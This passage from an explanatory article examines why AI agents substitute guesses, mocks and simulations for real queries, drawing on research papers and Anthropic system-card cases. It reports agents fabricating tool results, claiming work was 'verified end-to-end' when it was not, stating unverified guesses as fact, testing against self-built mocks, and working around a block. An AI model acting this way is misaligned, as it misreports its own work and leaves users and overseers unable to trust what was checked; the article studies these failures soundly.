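# Why AI agents model their environment instead of querying it, and how to correct it

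## What does it mean for an agent to model its environment instead of querying it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result until it stops. Its environment is the real system it acts on, such as a codebase, a database, a website or a dataset. Most agents can inspect that system directly by reading a file, calling a web service or running a program. A query is an action taken mainly to learn the environment's actual state, and an observation is whatever the environment returns.

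Agents that can query their environment sometimes don't. The model writes down what a file probably contains, or builds a small imitation of a service and works against that, then continues the task as if it had made the query. A stand-in is anything an agent uses in place of an observation. Stand-ins can be reasonable, and programmers use them every day, because looking takes time and money and many predictions are good enough to act on. The problem is the habit of relying on a stand-in when the agent could have looked and the task depended on the answer.

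### The agent loop

A language model produces text and can do nothing else. To let it act, developers put software around it, the harness, which runs its requests and hands back the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, sets out the sequence:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, along with a list of tools and the inputs each tool takes.
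2. The model writes a tool call, a structured piece of text with the tool's name and its arguments, and stops.
3. The harness reads the call and performs the operation, for instance a database query or a file write.
4. The harness wraps the output in a result block, adds it to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model reads the result and writes either another tool call, which starts the cycle again, or a final answer.

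Anthropic stresses that the model "never runs anything on its own". Information from the outside world reaches it only during the harness's turn. Anthropic's developer guide, *Building effective agents*, calls it crucial that agents gain "ground truth" from the environment at each step, and they gain it during that turn.

The model mostly decides how much ground truth an agent collects. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes the common design, ReAct, as alternating between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought only changes the text the model is working from, so the agent gets new information from its environment only by taking an action and receiving an observation. The same model picks the strategy, chooses and formats each action, and judges whether the result is adequate. If it judges that it has enough information, nothing in the basic loop overrules it.

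Observations reach the model as text, which the model also generates. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude's training included thousands of successful runs with the company's standard tools, so such a model can write a convincing tool result itself, with the right field names and a plausible timestamp. The wording may not reveal that the result is invented. A passage counts as an observation only if the harness put it there after running something.

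*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes one way an agent can write a tool call but still answer from its own prediction of the result. The harness in those experiments accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and gave the final answer priority. When some models wrote both at once, the episode ended without running the tool call, and the answer stated the result the model had expected.

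Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the difference between an observation and a prediction in symbols. When an agent takes action aₜ, the real environment, in state sₜ, produces a new state and an observation:

(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | sₜ, aₜ)

A language model that predicts the response draws from a different distribution:

ôₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | d, hₜ, aₜ)

Here d is a description of the environment, hₜ is the history of the interaction so far, and the hat on ô marks a prediction. The real state sₜ no longer appears. If a fact about the state is in neither the description nor the history, the prediction can reflect only what such systems are usually like. Long and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes the file report.txt. The deletion may print nothing, but it determines what a later attempt to read the file will return, so a simulator that loses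 track of the deletion will get that later result wrong.

### An order export

Suppose a shop asks an agent to export all its orders to a spreadsheet. The shop's web service holds 2,350 orders and returns 100 per page. The agent assumes that one response contains all of them.

The shop is invented, but its set-up is ordinary. According to *Pagination*, a page of the WordPress documentation, the publishing system's web interface returns at most 100 records per request because large queries can slow a site down. WooCommerce, shop software that works through the same interface, returns 10 items unless the caller asks for more.

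The shop's orders fill 24 pages, with 100 on each page except the last, which has 50. Code that makes a single request writes 100 rows and leaves out the other 2,250 orders. It raises no error because the service worked as documented. The spreadsheet opens normally and has believable names and prices.

The agent could have checked its assumption with one query. WooCommerce includes the total number of records in the X-WP-Total header of every response of this kind, and the number of pages in X-WP-TotalPages. An agent that requests the first page of orders and reads those headers learns that there are 2,350 orders on 24 pages. On a service without such headers, the agent can request page 2, and if any orders come back, the assumption is false.

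### Four forms of stand-in

The simplest form is stating an easy-to-check guess as fact. The agent tells the shop that the service returns all orders in one response, without calling it or reading its documentation, and writes the export on that assumption. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety and capability report published with those models, calls this "skipped cheap verification". In one case, Mythos 5 was monitoring a software release and reported that it saw no errors. It had searched for only one error name, while about 77,000 errors accumulated under others.

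That agent did look at something, and so do many agents that guess. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) degraded tool results to see how agents would respond. One agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported $32,000 as the total revenue "across all rows", when the true figure was $48,750. The agent added the rows correctly, but nothing it had observed showed that these were all the rows. An agent that fetches one page of orders and reports on the whole shop makes the same mistake, even though its tool is working properly.

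A fabricated observation is text presented as the result of a tool call or measurement that never happened. In the shop example, the agent might write a successful response containing a list of orders and no second page. Or it might report that it ran the export and saved 1,312 orders, when the trace, the full record of the run, contains no request to the service. In a real case from the system card, Mythos 5 opened a test session to find out whether credentials with the same name in two vaults would collide, did nothing in the session, and reported the collision as a finding. When the user pushed back, the model checked, found the session empty and admitted that "we never looked".

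Researchers define fabrication differently. Gurram counts an answer as fabricated if the agent got no tool output but still asserts an action or result that only a tool could have supplied; refusals, placeholders and statements of intent do not count. Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong or unsupported value that an agent asserts, including the half-read table, so the two papers' rates measure different things. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents on business software, divides fabrication more finely into invented identifiers and timestamps, invented state (a file that does not exist), claimed actions missing from the trace, and claims of success that the evidence contradicts. An invented identifier is usually a guess stated as fact, while a claimed action missing from the trace is a fabricated observation in the strict sense.

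A built artefact is a stand-in that runs, such as a mock (code that imitates a component and returns answers fixed in advance), a simulator, or a synthetic dataset. Here the agent writes a mock order service that returns three made-up orders on a single page, points the export at it, and gets a passing test. The trace contains a real tool call and real output, so this form is harder to spot than a fabricated observation. The output accurately reflects the mock, but the agent gave the mock one page because it assumed the shop's service has one page. The test was therefore very unlikely to fail, and a short probability calculation can show how little evidence the pass adds.

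*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) offers some evidence that coding agents use mocks more than other contributors do. It analyzed over 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 software repositories and found that agents were more likely to modify tests and to add mocks to them. It leaves for later work the question of how many of those mocks were avoidable, and many were presumably fine.

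The remaining form is a prediction inside the model's reasoning. Before writing any code, the model predicts that the orders endpoint will return a complete list, so the export needs no loop over pages. It doesn't tell the user about this prediction or build anything to test it, so the only visible sign is the missing loop. Anthropic tests for something close to this under the name "lazy investigation". The model gets questions about a codebase that look easy but require tracing function calls across several files. Anthropic observes that Claude often cuts corners here and assumes what the code does from a reasonable guess about what a variable does.

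Predictions of this kind probably underlie most of the other forms. A mock is a prediction written as code, and an agent that makes a confident false statement about the service is presenting its prediction as fact. Agents need to predict what their actions will do in order to plan, so predicting is not itself a mistake. A prediction becomes a stand-in for the environment when the agent relies on it where it should have checked.

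### Missing access, requested simulation and deception

An agent without access to the real system cannot query it, so a stand-in may be the best thing available. One of Anthropic's tests shows how access changes the correct behaviour. The tester asks for the exact command to run a program that the model has not seen in training. In one version the model has no tools and should admit that it does not know. In another it has tools, and the user quotes a subtly wrong example from a teammate. The model still does not know the command, but it can now find out, so it should check the example.

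An agent that lacks access to its environment can't be blamed for not checking it, but it shouldn't claim that it did. For the system card of its Claude Mythos Preview model (2026), Anthropic wrote 500 prompts that asked a model to run code, read a file or query a database without the necessary tool. Earlier models frequently made up tool calls and results, as if a shell or database had run. Mythos Preview consistently said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run. An agent without credentials for the shop could likewise say so and provide a script that keeps requesting pages until one comes back empty.

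Requested simulation is different. Long and colleagues built a system in which one language model plays the environment for another, because the original terminal or company software may be unavailable even when records of past sessions survive. To test for destructive behaviour in coding sessions, Anthropic returned the actual files for file reads and had Claude Opus 4.7 simulate the other tool responses from a written specification. Kaynar and colleagues run their experiments on a real file system but use a mock web server so that runs are reproducible. In each case, the researchers chose the simulation and can take it into account when they interpret the results. Similarly, if the shop's developer asks for a unit test with a fake order service, an agent that writes one is doing its job. The same fake is an instance of the habit when the agent builds it unasked, although it could easily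 query the real service, and treats the result as if it came from the shop.

A false statement usually counts as deception only if the speaker contradicts its own belief. MASK, a benchmark that Anthropic uses, applies this test to models by eliciting what a model believes about a question and counting a lie if the model contradicts that answer under pressure. By this measure, an agent that mistakes one page of a shop's orders for all of them is not lying, because its statement matches its mistaken belief. Fabricated observations are more suspicious because they are false statements about the agent's own conduct, which the trace records. But the harness in Gurram's experiments produced such statements accidentally because of how it parsed the model's output, so even a fabricated observation doesn't prove intent to deceive.

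Anthropic writes that there is "no bright line" between a model that ignores mistakes and one that misses them, but expects ignoring to become the likelier explanation as models get better at spotting errors. It therefore treats failures of diligence as potential alignment failures, meaning signs that a model's aims may differ from its developer's intentions. That seems a sensible policy for a developer, but it does not help much with a single bad export, because the trace may fit either explanation.

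### Disclosed and concealed stand-ins

Honesty also depends on what the agent reports, which is easier to judge than intent. Suppose two agents write identical code and test the export against the same three-order mock. Both spreadsheets are missing 2,250 orders. One agent reports that it used a fake service, has not contacted the real one, and is assuming that all orders arrive in one response. The other reports "tested and working". Both made a poor choice, because one request to the real service would have shown whether that assumption was true. But the first report is honest, and a shop owner who knows that there are thousands of orders can catch the problem by reading it. The second report misleads the owner about what the agent checked, which gives the owner a reason not to look for problems.

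An agent can conceal that it skipped a test even when it names checks it did run. In another case from Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 edited a workflow for revenue reports and ran several offline checks, including a simulation of its permission rules. It was also supposed to run the actual workflow, but didn't. Its message to the user listed some of the offline checks under the heading "verified end-to-end", and the workflow failed as soon as the user ran it. If the message had said "checked offline, not yet run", the workflow would still have failed, but the user would have known what was left to test.

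## When is a prediction enough, and when should the agent look?

In the order export, the agent should clearly have looked, because a check would have taken one request and the wrong guess left 2,250 orders out of the spreadsheet. Most cases are less clear-cut. An agent working in a large codebase makes hundreds of small assumptions, for example that a configuration file follows the usual format or that a function does what its name suggests, and it would never finish if it checked them all. Decision theory has a simple rule for choosing which ones to check, but the rule depends on an estimate of how likely each guess is to be right, and agents tend to set that estimate too high.

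### The value of looking

Ronald Howard worked out the theory in "Information Value Theory", a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Claude Shannon's information theory measures information by probabilities alone. Howard pointed out that if losing everything in the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of the two events is equally informative by Shannon's measure. Someone making a decision also needs to know how good or bad each outcome would be.

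For an agent with one guess and a query that always returns the truth, the calculation takes three numbers:

- q, the chance that the guess is right
- L, the loss if the agent acts on the guess and it is wrong
- c, the cost of looking

An agent that acts on its guess loses (1 − q) × L on average. An agent that looks first pays c and avoids that loss. So it should look when

(1 − q) × L > c

Suppose a wrong guess about the shop's pages takes 60 minutes to fix, because someone has to notice the missing orders, find the cause and rerun the export. Requesting a page and reading its headers takes half a minute.

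| Chance the guess is right | Average time a check saves | Cost of the check | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Look |
| 0.99 | 0.6 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Look, but only just |
| 0.995 | 0.3 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Act on the guess |
| 0.999 | 0.06 minutes | 0.5 minutes | Act on the guess |

The two choices are equally good when q = 1 − c/L, which is about 0.992 here, so an agent that is 99% sure should still check. If a wrong guess wasted only two minutes, the threshold would drop to 0.75. Many programming mistakes waste little time. For example, a misspelled function name crashes the program immediately, so running the code is the check. The export raises no error, which is why L is so large.

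A query has no value if its answer would not change what the agent does. An agent that will loop over pages anyway doesn't need to know how many there are, and writing code that works either way is often less work than finding out. A query can also fail to reveal a wrong guess. If the agent tries its export on a test shop with 40 orders, they all fit on one page, so the export succeeds with or without the loop. When a query reveals a wrong guess with probability r, the left side of the rule becomes r × (1 − q) × L, and in the test shop r is close to zero.

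Judging guesses one at a time can mislead too. Howard used a company bidding for a contract to show that learning two independent facts together can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. A simpler case is when one check covers many guesses. Suppose an agent makes 20 independent guesses, each with a 0.995 chance of being right. According to the table, none is worth its own half-minute check. But the chance that at least one is wrong is about 9.5%, so a single half-minute run of the whole program that would expose any wrong guess saves 5.7 minutes on average.

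Looking takes money as well as time. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) judges each tool call by whether the model needs help, how much the call improves the result and whether the improvement justifies the price. In two set-ups where GPT-5.5 decided when to search the web, its searches for the whole task cost $0.94 in one and $5.80 in the other. The paper concludes that models do not yet decide when to call a tool in a principled way.

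Such decisions are hard to grade because a run shows what happened after the agent looked or after it didn't, but not both. *ToolGate* (2026), which treats tool calls as a value-of-information problem, notes this obstacle. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) avoids it in environments that can restore a saved state. Its method returns to the same point repeatedly, tries each available action and records the success, the resources used and any critical errors that follow. A predictor trained on those records can then estimate the consequences of an action before the agent takes it.

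### Overconfident agents skip checks worth making

Suppose the agent believes that its guess about the shop has a 0.995 chance of being right, and the true figure is 0.9. It calculates that a check would save 0.3 minutes on average, less than the half minute the check takes, so it skips it. The check would actually have saved 6 minutes on average, so each such decision wastes 5.5 minutes. The agent applied the rule correctly, but the rule depends on the chance of error, which the agent underestimated by a factor of 20, even though 0.995 and 0.9 may look similar.

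In practice, agents' confidence is off by more than that. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but 35% of the patches worked. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77% and 22% worked, and with Claude Opus 4.5, it was 61% and 27% worked.

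One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before any work began, an agent put the chance of success at 45% and said the biggest risk was getting the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the browser's underlying software, without an external reference. An agent that reviewed the finished patch found the logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code anchors the reviewer, and the same could happen to an agent that rereads its own mock.

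These estimates are for whole tasks, so the rule can't use them directly as values of q for single facts, but they do indicate that an agent's stated confidence is a poor input. Statistical rescaling can correct the average. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it reduced the typical gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to about 1. But the agents gave working and failing patches nearly the same estimates, and rescaling doesn't change that. The agent would know that it is wrong more often than it thought, but not which guess to check. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds confidence consistently above the success rate, but gives more reason to hope that the scores can at least rank cases from safer to riskier.

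Models seem able to apply the rule if given good numbers. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) states the rule in terms of rewards. Each check multiplies the agent's final reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1. A guess earns q on average, while a check that settles the question earns γ, so the agent should guess only if q > γ. This is the earlier rule with L = 1 and c = 1 − γ.

The first test was a puzzle with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The agent can pay to inspect a box or commit to one. Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the reference policy in 23% of 100 puzzles without the probabilities for each box and in 94% with them. Part of that difference was inevitable, because the policy depends on those probabilities. But the model also had to reason explicitly about whether to inspect or commit. With its reasoning switched off, it followed the policy in only 20%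 of puzzles, even when the prompt gave it the probabilities.

In a more realistic task, the agent had to load a data file without knowing its format: which character separated the columns, which marked quotations, and how many header rows to skip. The filename's hint was right about two thirds of the time. The agent could test one of these properties or run its code on a guess, and Ding and colleagues varied the penalty for each. Both the untrained model and one trained on the task always tested first, even when finding out by running the code carried a smaller penalty. Giving the model estimated probabilities made its behaviour vary with the penalties, but the untrained model's reward rose only slightly, from 0.229 to 0.240.

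So agents don't always look too little. The instructions in this task listed testing as one of three moves, which may be why the model tested so consistently. When an agent writes an export, nothing reminds it that it is about to guess.

### Good reasons for a stand-in

The rule applies only when looking is safe and permitted. Reading a file is usually both, but carrying out an action to see what it does may not be. In that case, a simulation can be the better choice even if it is less accurate than the real system.

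Irreversible actions are the clearest case for simulating before acting. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent trapped in a room. It can try to break a metal door or crawl through an air vent, and can't undo either. The agent simulates both, learns that the door is too strong and that the vent leads out, and only then acts. An agent that is about to delete records or charge customers' cards is in a similar position. It can safely query the current records, but it should test the deletion on a copy of the database or with a dry run, which reports what a program would do without doing it.

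An agent with a good simulator may not use it well. Qian and colleagues let nine models that process images and text try actions in an exact copy of the environment, for tasks such as moving boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. Some models used the copy in fewer than 1% of cases. Most models did worse on average when they had it, though the GPT-5 models were an exception. Within the GPT family, the larger models used the copy less often. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the models' confidence in their own reasoning, which would make it the same problem as skipping a query.

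Testing a single component is another good use. If the developer wants to know whether the export formats refunds correctly, using the real shop adds little except delay, and the shop may have no refunds that day. A fake order service can return a refund every time. It can also produce an empty page or a timeout on demand, which rarely happen during a test against the real service. Such a test checks the export's own code, whereas the three-order mock was used in place of checking the real service.

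Agents also need predictions to plan. They can't try every possible sequence of actions, so they have to compare some in advance, and the comparison is better if it starts from things they have observed. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Pouplin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that extracts short facts from each attempt at a task, such as the position of a hole in a frozen lake. The agent tests each fact by replaying the attempt, and keeps it only if it makes the model's predictions of what happened next more accurate. On the next attempt, the model uses the facts to simulate several steps ahead. The agent earned more reward than agents that searched without such facts, and when the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the facts hurt performance most.

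Finally, an agent may be able to look but not have permission. Credentials that happen to work on a customer database don't authorize the agent to browse it. The agent shouldn't weigh c against L on its own in this case, because c falls on people who haven't agreed to it. It can work from documentation or synthetic records and report that it did, or it can ask. *Agents' Last Doubt* lists asking the user and handing the decision to a human alongside acting and gathering evidence. The shop owner's answer about how the service returns orders may be just as good as a request to the service.

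### More thinking or more looking

None of these reasons applies to an agent that could read the file safely, is allowed to, and infers its contents instead. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) named the choice between reasoning and acting the reasoning-action dilemma and made the first large attempt to measure how models handle it. They define overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment.

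They ran 19 models, including OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues from GitHub. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each of the 3,908 runs, without seeing whether the fix had worked, and scored it from 0 to 10. Three patterns raised the score:

- Analysis paralysis: the agent plans at length and does very little.
- Rogue actions: after a setback, the agent issues several actions at once without waiting for the first result.
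- Premature disengagement: the agent stops because it predicts that its fix works, or that no fix is possible, without checking.

Four experts scored 20 of the runs by hand and largely agreed with the model's scores. The scale measures contact with the environment rather than good judgement. Under the scoring instructions, an agent that keeps applying the same failing fix gets a 0, the best score, as long as it waits for each error message.

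Models trained to reason at length averaged 3.5 on this scale, and other models averaged 2.2. For each extra point, the share of issues resolved was about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and 16 points lower among the others. This comparison can't separate the effect of overthinking from that of general ability, because smaller models had higher overthinking scores and would presumably fix fewer bugs anyway. An agent that quits before applying its fix also gets a high score, and it fails almost by definition.

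Repeated runs of one model give better evidence. With its reasoning effort set to low, o1 resolved 21.0% of the issues. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice on each issue and kept the run with the lower overthinking score, the rate rose to 27.3%. Three runs per issue raised it to 30.3%, slightly above the 29.1% that o1 achieved at high effort, and cost about $1,200 instead of $1,400. The model and the issues were the same, so choosing runs by this score does select better ones. It is still uncertain whether those runs succeeded because the agent looked more, since an agent may also interact more with the environment when a problem is going well.

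Long reasoning does little harm if the agent also checks its environment. The results don't quite support the idea, implied by the word "overthinking", that these agents think too much. At high effort, o1 reasoned more than at low effort but scored slightly lower on overthinking (2.4 against 2.8). DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, which has no special training in reasoning.

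In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared the two ways of spending effort more directly. Their agent, based on the model Gemma 3 12B, succeeded on about 23% of 62 website tasks from the WebArena benchmark. They then gave it more computation in three ways. The first was to prompt it to think again before each action. The second was to have it generate several candidate actions at each step and take the most common one. The third was to let it work normally until it declared the task finished, then tell it to reconsider, so that it could go back and take more steps.

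The extra steps raised the success rate to at least 28%, while the other two methods gained less than three percentage points for a similar amount of generated text. With only 62 tasks, a five-point gain is about three more successes, so the size of the difference is uncertain. I find the explanation more persuasive than the numbers. Each step on a website can bring new information, whereas longer thinking, as Shen and colleagues put it, "simply reorganizes information that the agent already has". In their example, an agent booking a hotel can reason at length about the one it has opened and still miss a better one further down the list.

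However, an agent told to check its answer may not look at the environment again. One agent had reported a driving time of 30 minutes. When asked to reconsider, it decided that this was plausible in typical traffic and kept its answer. Another realized on reflection that it had only displayed an address it was supposed to change, and went back to click the right button. Repeated reminders sometimes made the agent abandon correct answers, and performance on the map tasks fell.

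Shen and colleagues therefore also trained the agent to use extra steps, raising the step limit from 10 to 30 during training. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on public websites, its success rate rose from 55.8% to 64.8%. Training with a limit of 30 from the start lowered the rate to 45.2%, because the agent drifted into aimless clicking. The agent trained with the rising limit still made errors that more looking would not fix. For example, when asked for a software project created in 2022, it found one from 2021, noted that the date was wrong and submitted it anyway.

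More recent work on confidence fits the same pattern. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) asked agents to predict their own scores on long, specialized tasks. Giving them more information about the task reduced their overconfidence, while more reasoning had virtually no effect. An agent that is unsure whether its value of q is too high will probably learn more from one observation than from further reasoning.

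### What an imagined observation adds

Some agents predict the observation that each possible action would produce, then pick the action with the best predicted result. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, found that these predictions mostly repeat what the agent already believes. They were testing developers' usual explanation for the technique's gains, which is that the model knows its environment.

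The study used 1,590 decisions from 267 games of ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent finds and moves household objects. Each decision had four candidate actions, one of which was always impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had left. A conventional planning program with access to every object's location calculated the shortest route to the goal after each action, which gave every choice an exact grade. Three open models rated the actions from 1 to 9, and each model's highest-rated action counted as its choice.

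Chen and Chen kept this procedure fixed and changed only a short note beside each action. The note was the model's own simulation of the result, the true result from the game, or a simulation of one of the other actions. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which the model chose a best action. Random choice would score about 26%.

| Note beside each action | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
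|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| A simulation of another action | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The true observation | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

The models clearly read the notes, because wrong ones hurt and true ones helped. Their own simulations made almost no difference.

One decision shows how a simulation can mislead. An agent running on Llama 8B had to look at a CD under a desk lamp. It was standing at a garbage can and had just seen the CD there. The model rated the best action, taking the CD, 7.34. It rated going to the garbage can, where the agent already was, 6.82. When the model simulated that move, it described arriving at the garbage can and finding the CD, and the move's rating rose to 7.47, above the rating for taking the CD. In the real game, the move returns "Nothing happens." When the model saw that observation instead,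 it rated the move 5.04.

The model had written down the result it was meant to achieve and then treated it as evidence. Chen and Chen trace the general failure to misjudging whether an action can be carried out at all. Llama 8B simulated 86% of the impossible actions as if they had worked. The two larger models did so only about a quarter of the time, but the impossible actions they recognized were mostly ones they had already given the lowest rating without a simulation. In either case, the same model rated the actions and wrote the notes, so the simulation added no knowledge that wasn't already reflected in the ratings.

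Information from outside the model did help. Llama 8B gained 5.0 points when it read simulations by the stronger Qwen 27B, and 5.2 when the researchers corrected only the mistakes about whether an action was possible. True observations helped most in the 572 decisions where the best action was to visit or open something the agent had not yet seen, such as a closed drawer, whose contents a model can't learn by simulation. They raised accuracy there by 18 to 21 points, while the models' own simulations changed it by −3.0 to +2.1 points.

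The result was different when Qwen 27B played whole games. It completed 81.3% of 134 games when it rated actions without notes, 90.3% with its own simulations, and 88.8% with the true next observation beside each action. The simulations seemed to help as much as the true observations, even though they were mostly wrong. When the agent followed a simulation to an object it was looking for, the object was there 32% of the time, compared with 16% for first visits without simulations.

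Chen and Chen's explanation is that simulations work as reminders. The record of past observations grows as a game goes on, and an action such as "go to shelf 3" doesn't show that the agent found shelf 3 empty ten steps earlier. To simulate the visit, the model has to retrieve that observation, which then appears in the note next to the action when the model rates that action. For places the agent has not visited, the note states where such objects usually are, according to the model.

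Two further experiments support this. Notes that only repeated the agent's last observation of a place raised success to 87.3%, which was two thirds of the full gain. Attaching the simulations to the wrong actions lowered success to 76.1%, so the benefit did not come from having more text. In one game the agent had to find a watch. Without simulations, it searched shelves 1 to 12 and then searched them all again. With simulations, it moved on to other furniture and found the watch in a drawer. When the agent went to a place because a simulation predicted a watch there, it never found one, but the simulations kept it from returning to shelves it already knew were empty.

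The evidence is weaker for whole games than for single decisions. Gemma 31B also improved with simulations, from 70.9% to 76.9%, but it scored 77.6% when it took its first choice of action without rating alternatives. The study covers three open models simulating one step ahead in one text game, and larger models may simulate better. Reminders would presumably help any agent with a long history, however accurate its simulations.

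These agents also carried out each action they chose and read what the game returned. When the simulated watch wasn't in the armchair, the agent found out when it got there and tried somewhere else, so a wrong prediction wasted only one or two moves. The agent in the order export made an equally good prediction about the shop's service but never sent the request that would have corrected it.

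## How often do agents guess when they could check?

Nobody has measured how often agents skip a check as clearly worth making as the one in the order export. The closest evidence from real work comes from Anthropic, which reviewed 886 uses of one model by its own staff and found 41 cases where the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In controlled tests, where researchers can establish which questions a model needs help with, several small models skipped most of the tool calls they needed. Models in these tests also made many calls they didn't need, sometimes on the same task.

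### A review of 886 uses

Anthropic carried out the review in June 2026 to help judge whether Claude Mythos 5 could replace its researchers and engineers. It took a sample of day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of the model and had Claude search the transcripts for problems. One prompt asked for issues that were "unambiguously a problem" and seemed fixable. Another asked for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then grouped the issues into clusters, three of which concern stand-ins:

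| Cluster | Count | Share of 886 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | 4.6% |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8% |
| Invented key details that it never observed | 3 | 0.3% |

Unverified guesses were the largest of the five clusters that Anthropic illustrates. The remaining two cover working around a block (9) and ignoring an instruction or required step (4), but failing to check could be part of the problem there too. In one case, Mythos 5 built its own screenshot tool for a website, which risked taking over the user's browser during a video meeting. It hadn't checked its project notes, which already described a method that worked.

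In the example of an unverified guess, Mythos 5 monitored a software release by searching for a single error name. Six minutes after the release, the model reported no error movement at all to the user. An hour later, it still found no reason to switch the change off.

Mythos 5 then made a similar mistake when it investigated the errors it had missed. It estimated that the problem had affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests, but the true figure was around a million. It had based its estimate on log entries that some affected requests never produced, because they hung until the user gave up or a one-hour limit expired. It also blamed the release for an alert that had fired three and a half minutes before the release. That claim came from a subagent, a separate copy of the model working on part of the task, and Mythos 5 repeated it without comparing the times. When the user asked whether it was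 sure, the timestamps showed that the claim was wrong. Anthropic says that verification in this case took little effort and was highly valuable.

Mythos 5 wrongly reported a revenue workflow as "verified end-to-end". Instead of using a ready-made procedure for running the app and watching a real run, it told the user that "the run should go through". It later acknowledged that the procedure would have caught the fault.

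The invented detail was a security flaw. After an empty test session, Mythos 5 reported that credentials in two vaults collided. It said the system's choice between them was "indeterminate", so one customer's requests could run with another customer's credentials. The claim stood for 60 turns before the user questioned it. Mythos 5 then conceded that "indeterminate" implied it had seen the system behave unpredictably. The flaw might still exist, but the model had no test result showing whether it did.

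### What the counts leave out

The three clusters contain 60 issues, or about 7% of the 886 uses if no use appears twice. This percentage doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 guesses when it should check, because Anthropic didn't count the times a check was worth making. The failure rate for 41 unverified guesses would be about 0.5% if a check was worth making ten times in every use, but about 46% if it was worth making only once in every ten uses.

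The number of lapses is uncertain too. Claude flagged the issues, and Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with its labels, so some may be false alarms. But the review probably missed more lapses than it wrongly included. The mistakes in the three cases above were recorded because there was an incident, a failed run or a sceptical user. A wrong guess that nobody questioned is much harder to find in a transcript, and a guess that happened to be right may not look like a problem.

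Anthropic also describes four sessions it chose as typical, each scoring near the median for the value of the work. Two of them contain a similar error. In one, Mythos 5 presented a code change as "verified by tonight's run" although the code had changed since that run, and the user had to push it to run the final version. In the other, it wrongly told an engineer that customers' copies of a product lacked certain built-in search programs. Four sessions are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that such errors also occur in sessions that went well overall.

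The users all worked at Anthropic, which makes the model, and the examples it chose focus on engineering. Such users are better able than most to notice a suspicious claim. The clusters also have no separate category for tests that ran against mocks or for data that a research agent made up. Rates of invented tool results can depend on the harness as well as the model, so they may differ in other software.

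Anthropic looked for the same kinds of problems in Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, but published no counts or transcripts. It found that the model "often states easy-to-check guesses as facts", exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. These were among the main issues it observed, although it considered the model's weaknesses more modest overall than those of some earlier models. In an automated audit, Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task.

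Another Anthropic test, CoBench, gives a slight indication of how much the model investigates. A model receives a past snapshot of the company's code, logs, messages and documents, and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests shorter investigations may explain the difference, but doubts they affected the score much.

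Evidence on the next version, Mythos 5.2, is thinner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's report of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model in a biology exercise, such as citing research that was only shallowly relevant. Judging evidence badly is different from failing to collect it, so this doesn't settle whether the newer model skips fewer checks.

### Measuring which calls a model needs

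Controlled tests can supply the missing denominator. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) first established which questions each model could answer reliably without help. Earlier studies had usually asked people or a strong model to label whether each question needed a tool. But a small model may need a calculator for a multiplication that a large model always gets right.

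Cheng and colleagues therefore asked each model every question ten times without tools, and counted the model as needing a tool for that question unless all ten answers were correct. This standard is strict, because a model with a 95% chance of answering correctly would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A model with a chance of about 93% would be as likely as not to get all ten right, so the definition works roughly like the earlier rule for when to look, with a threshold of 0.93 for q.

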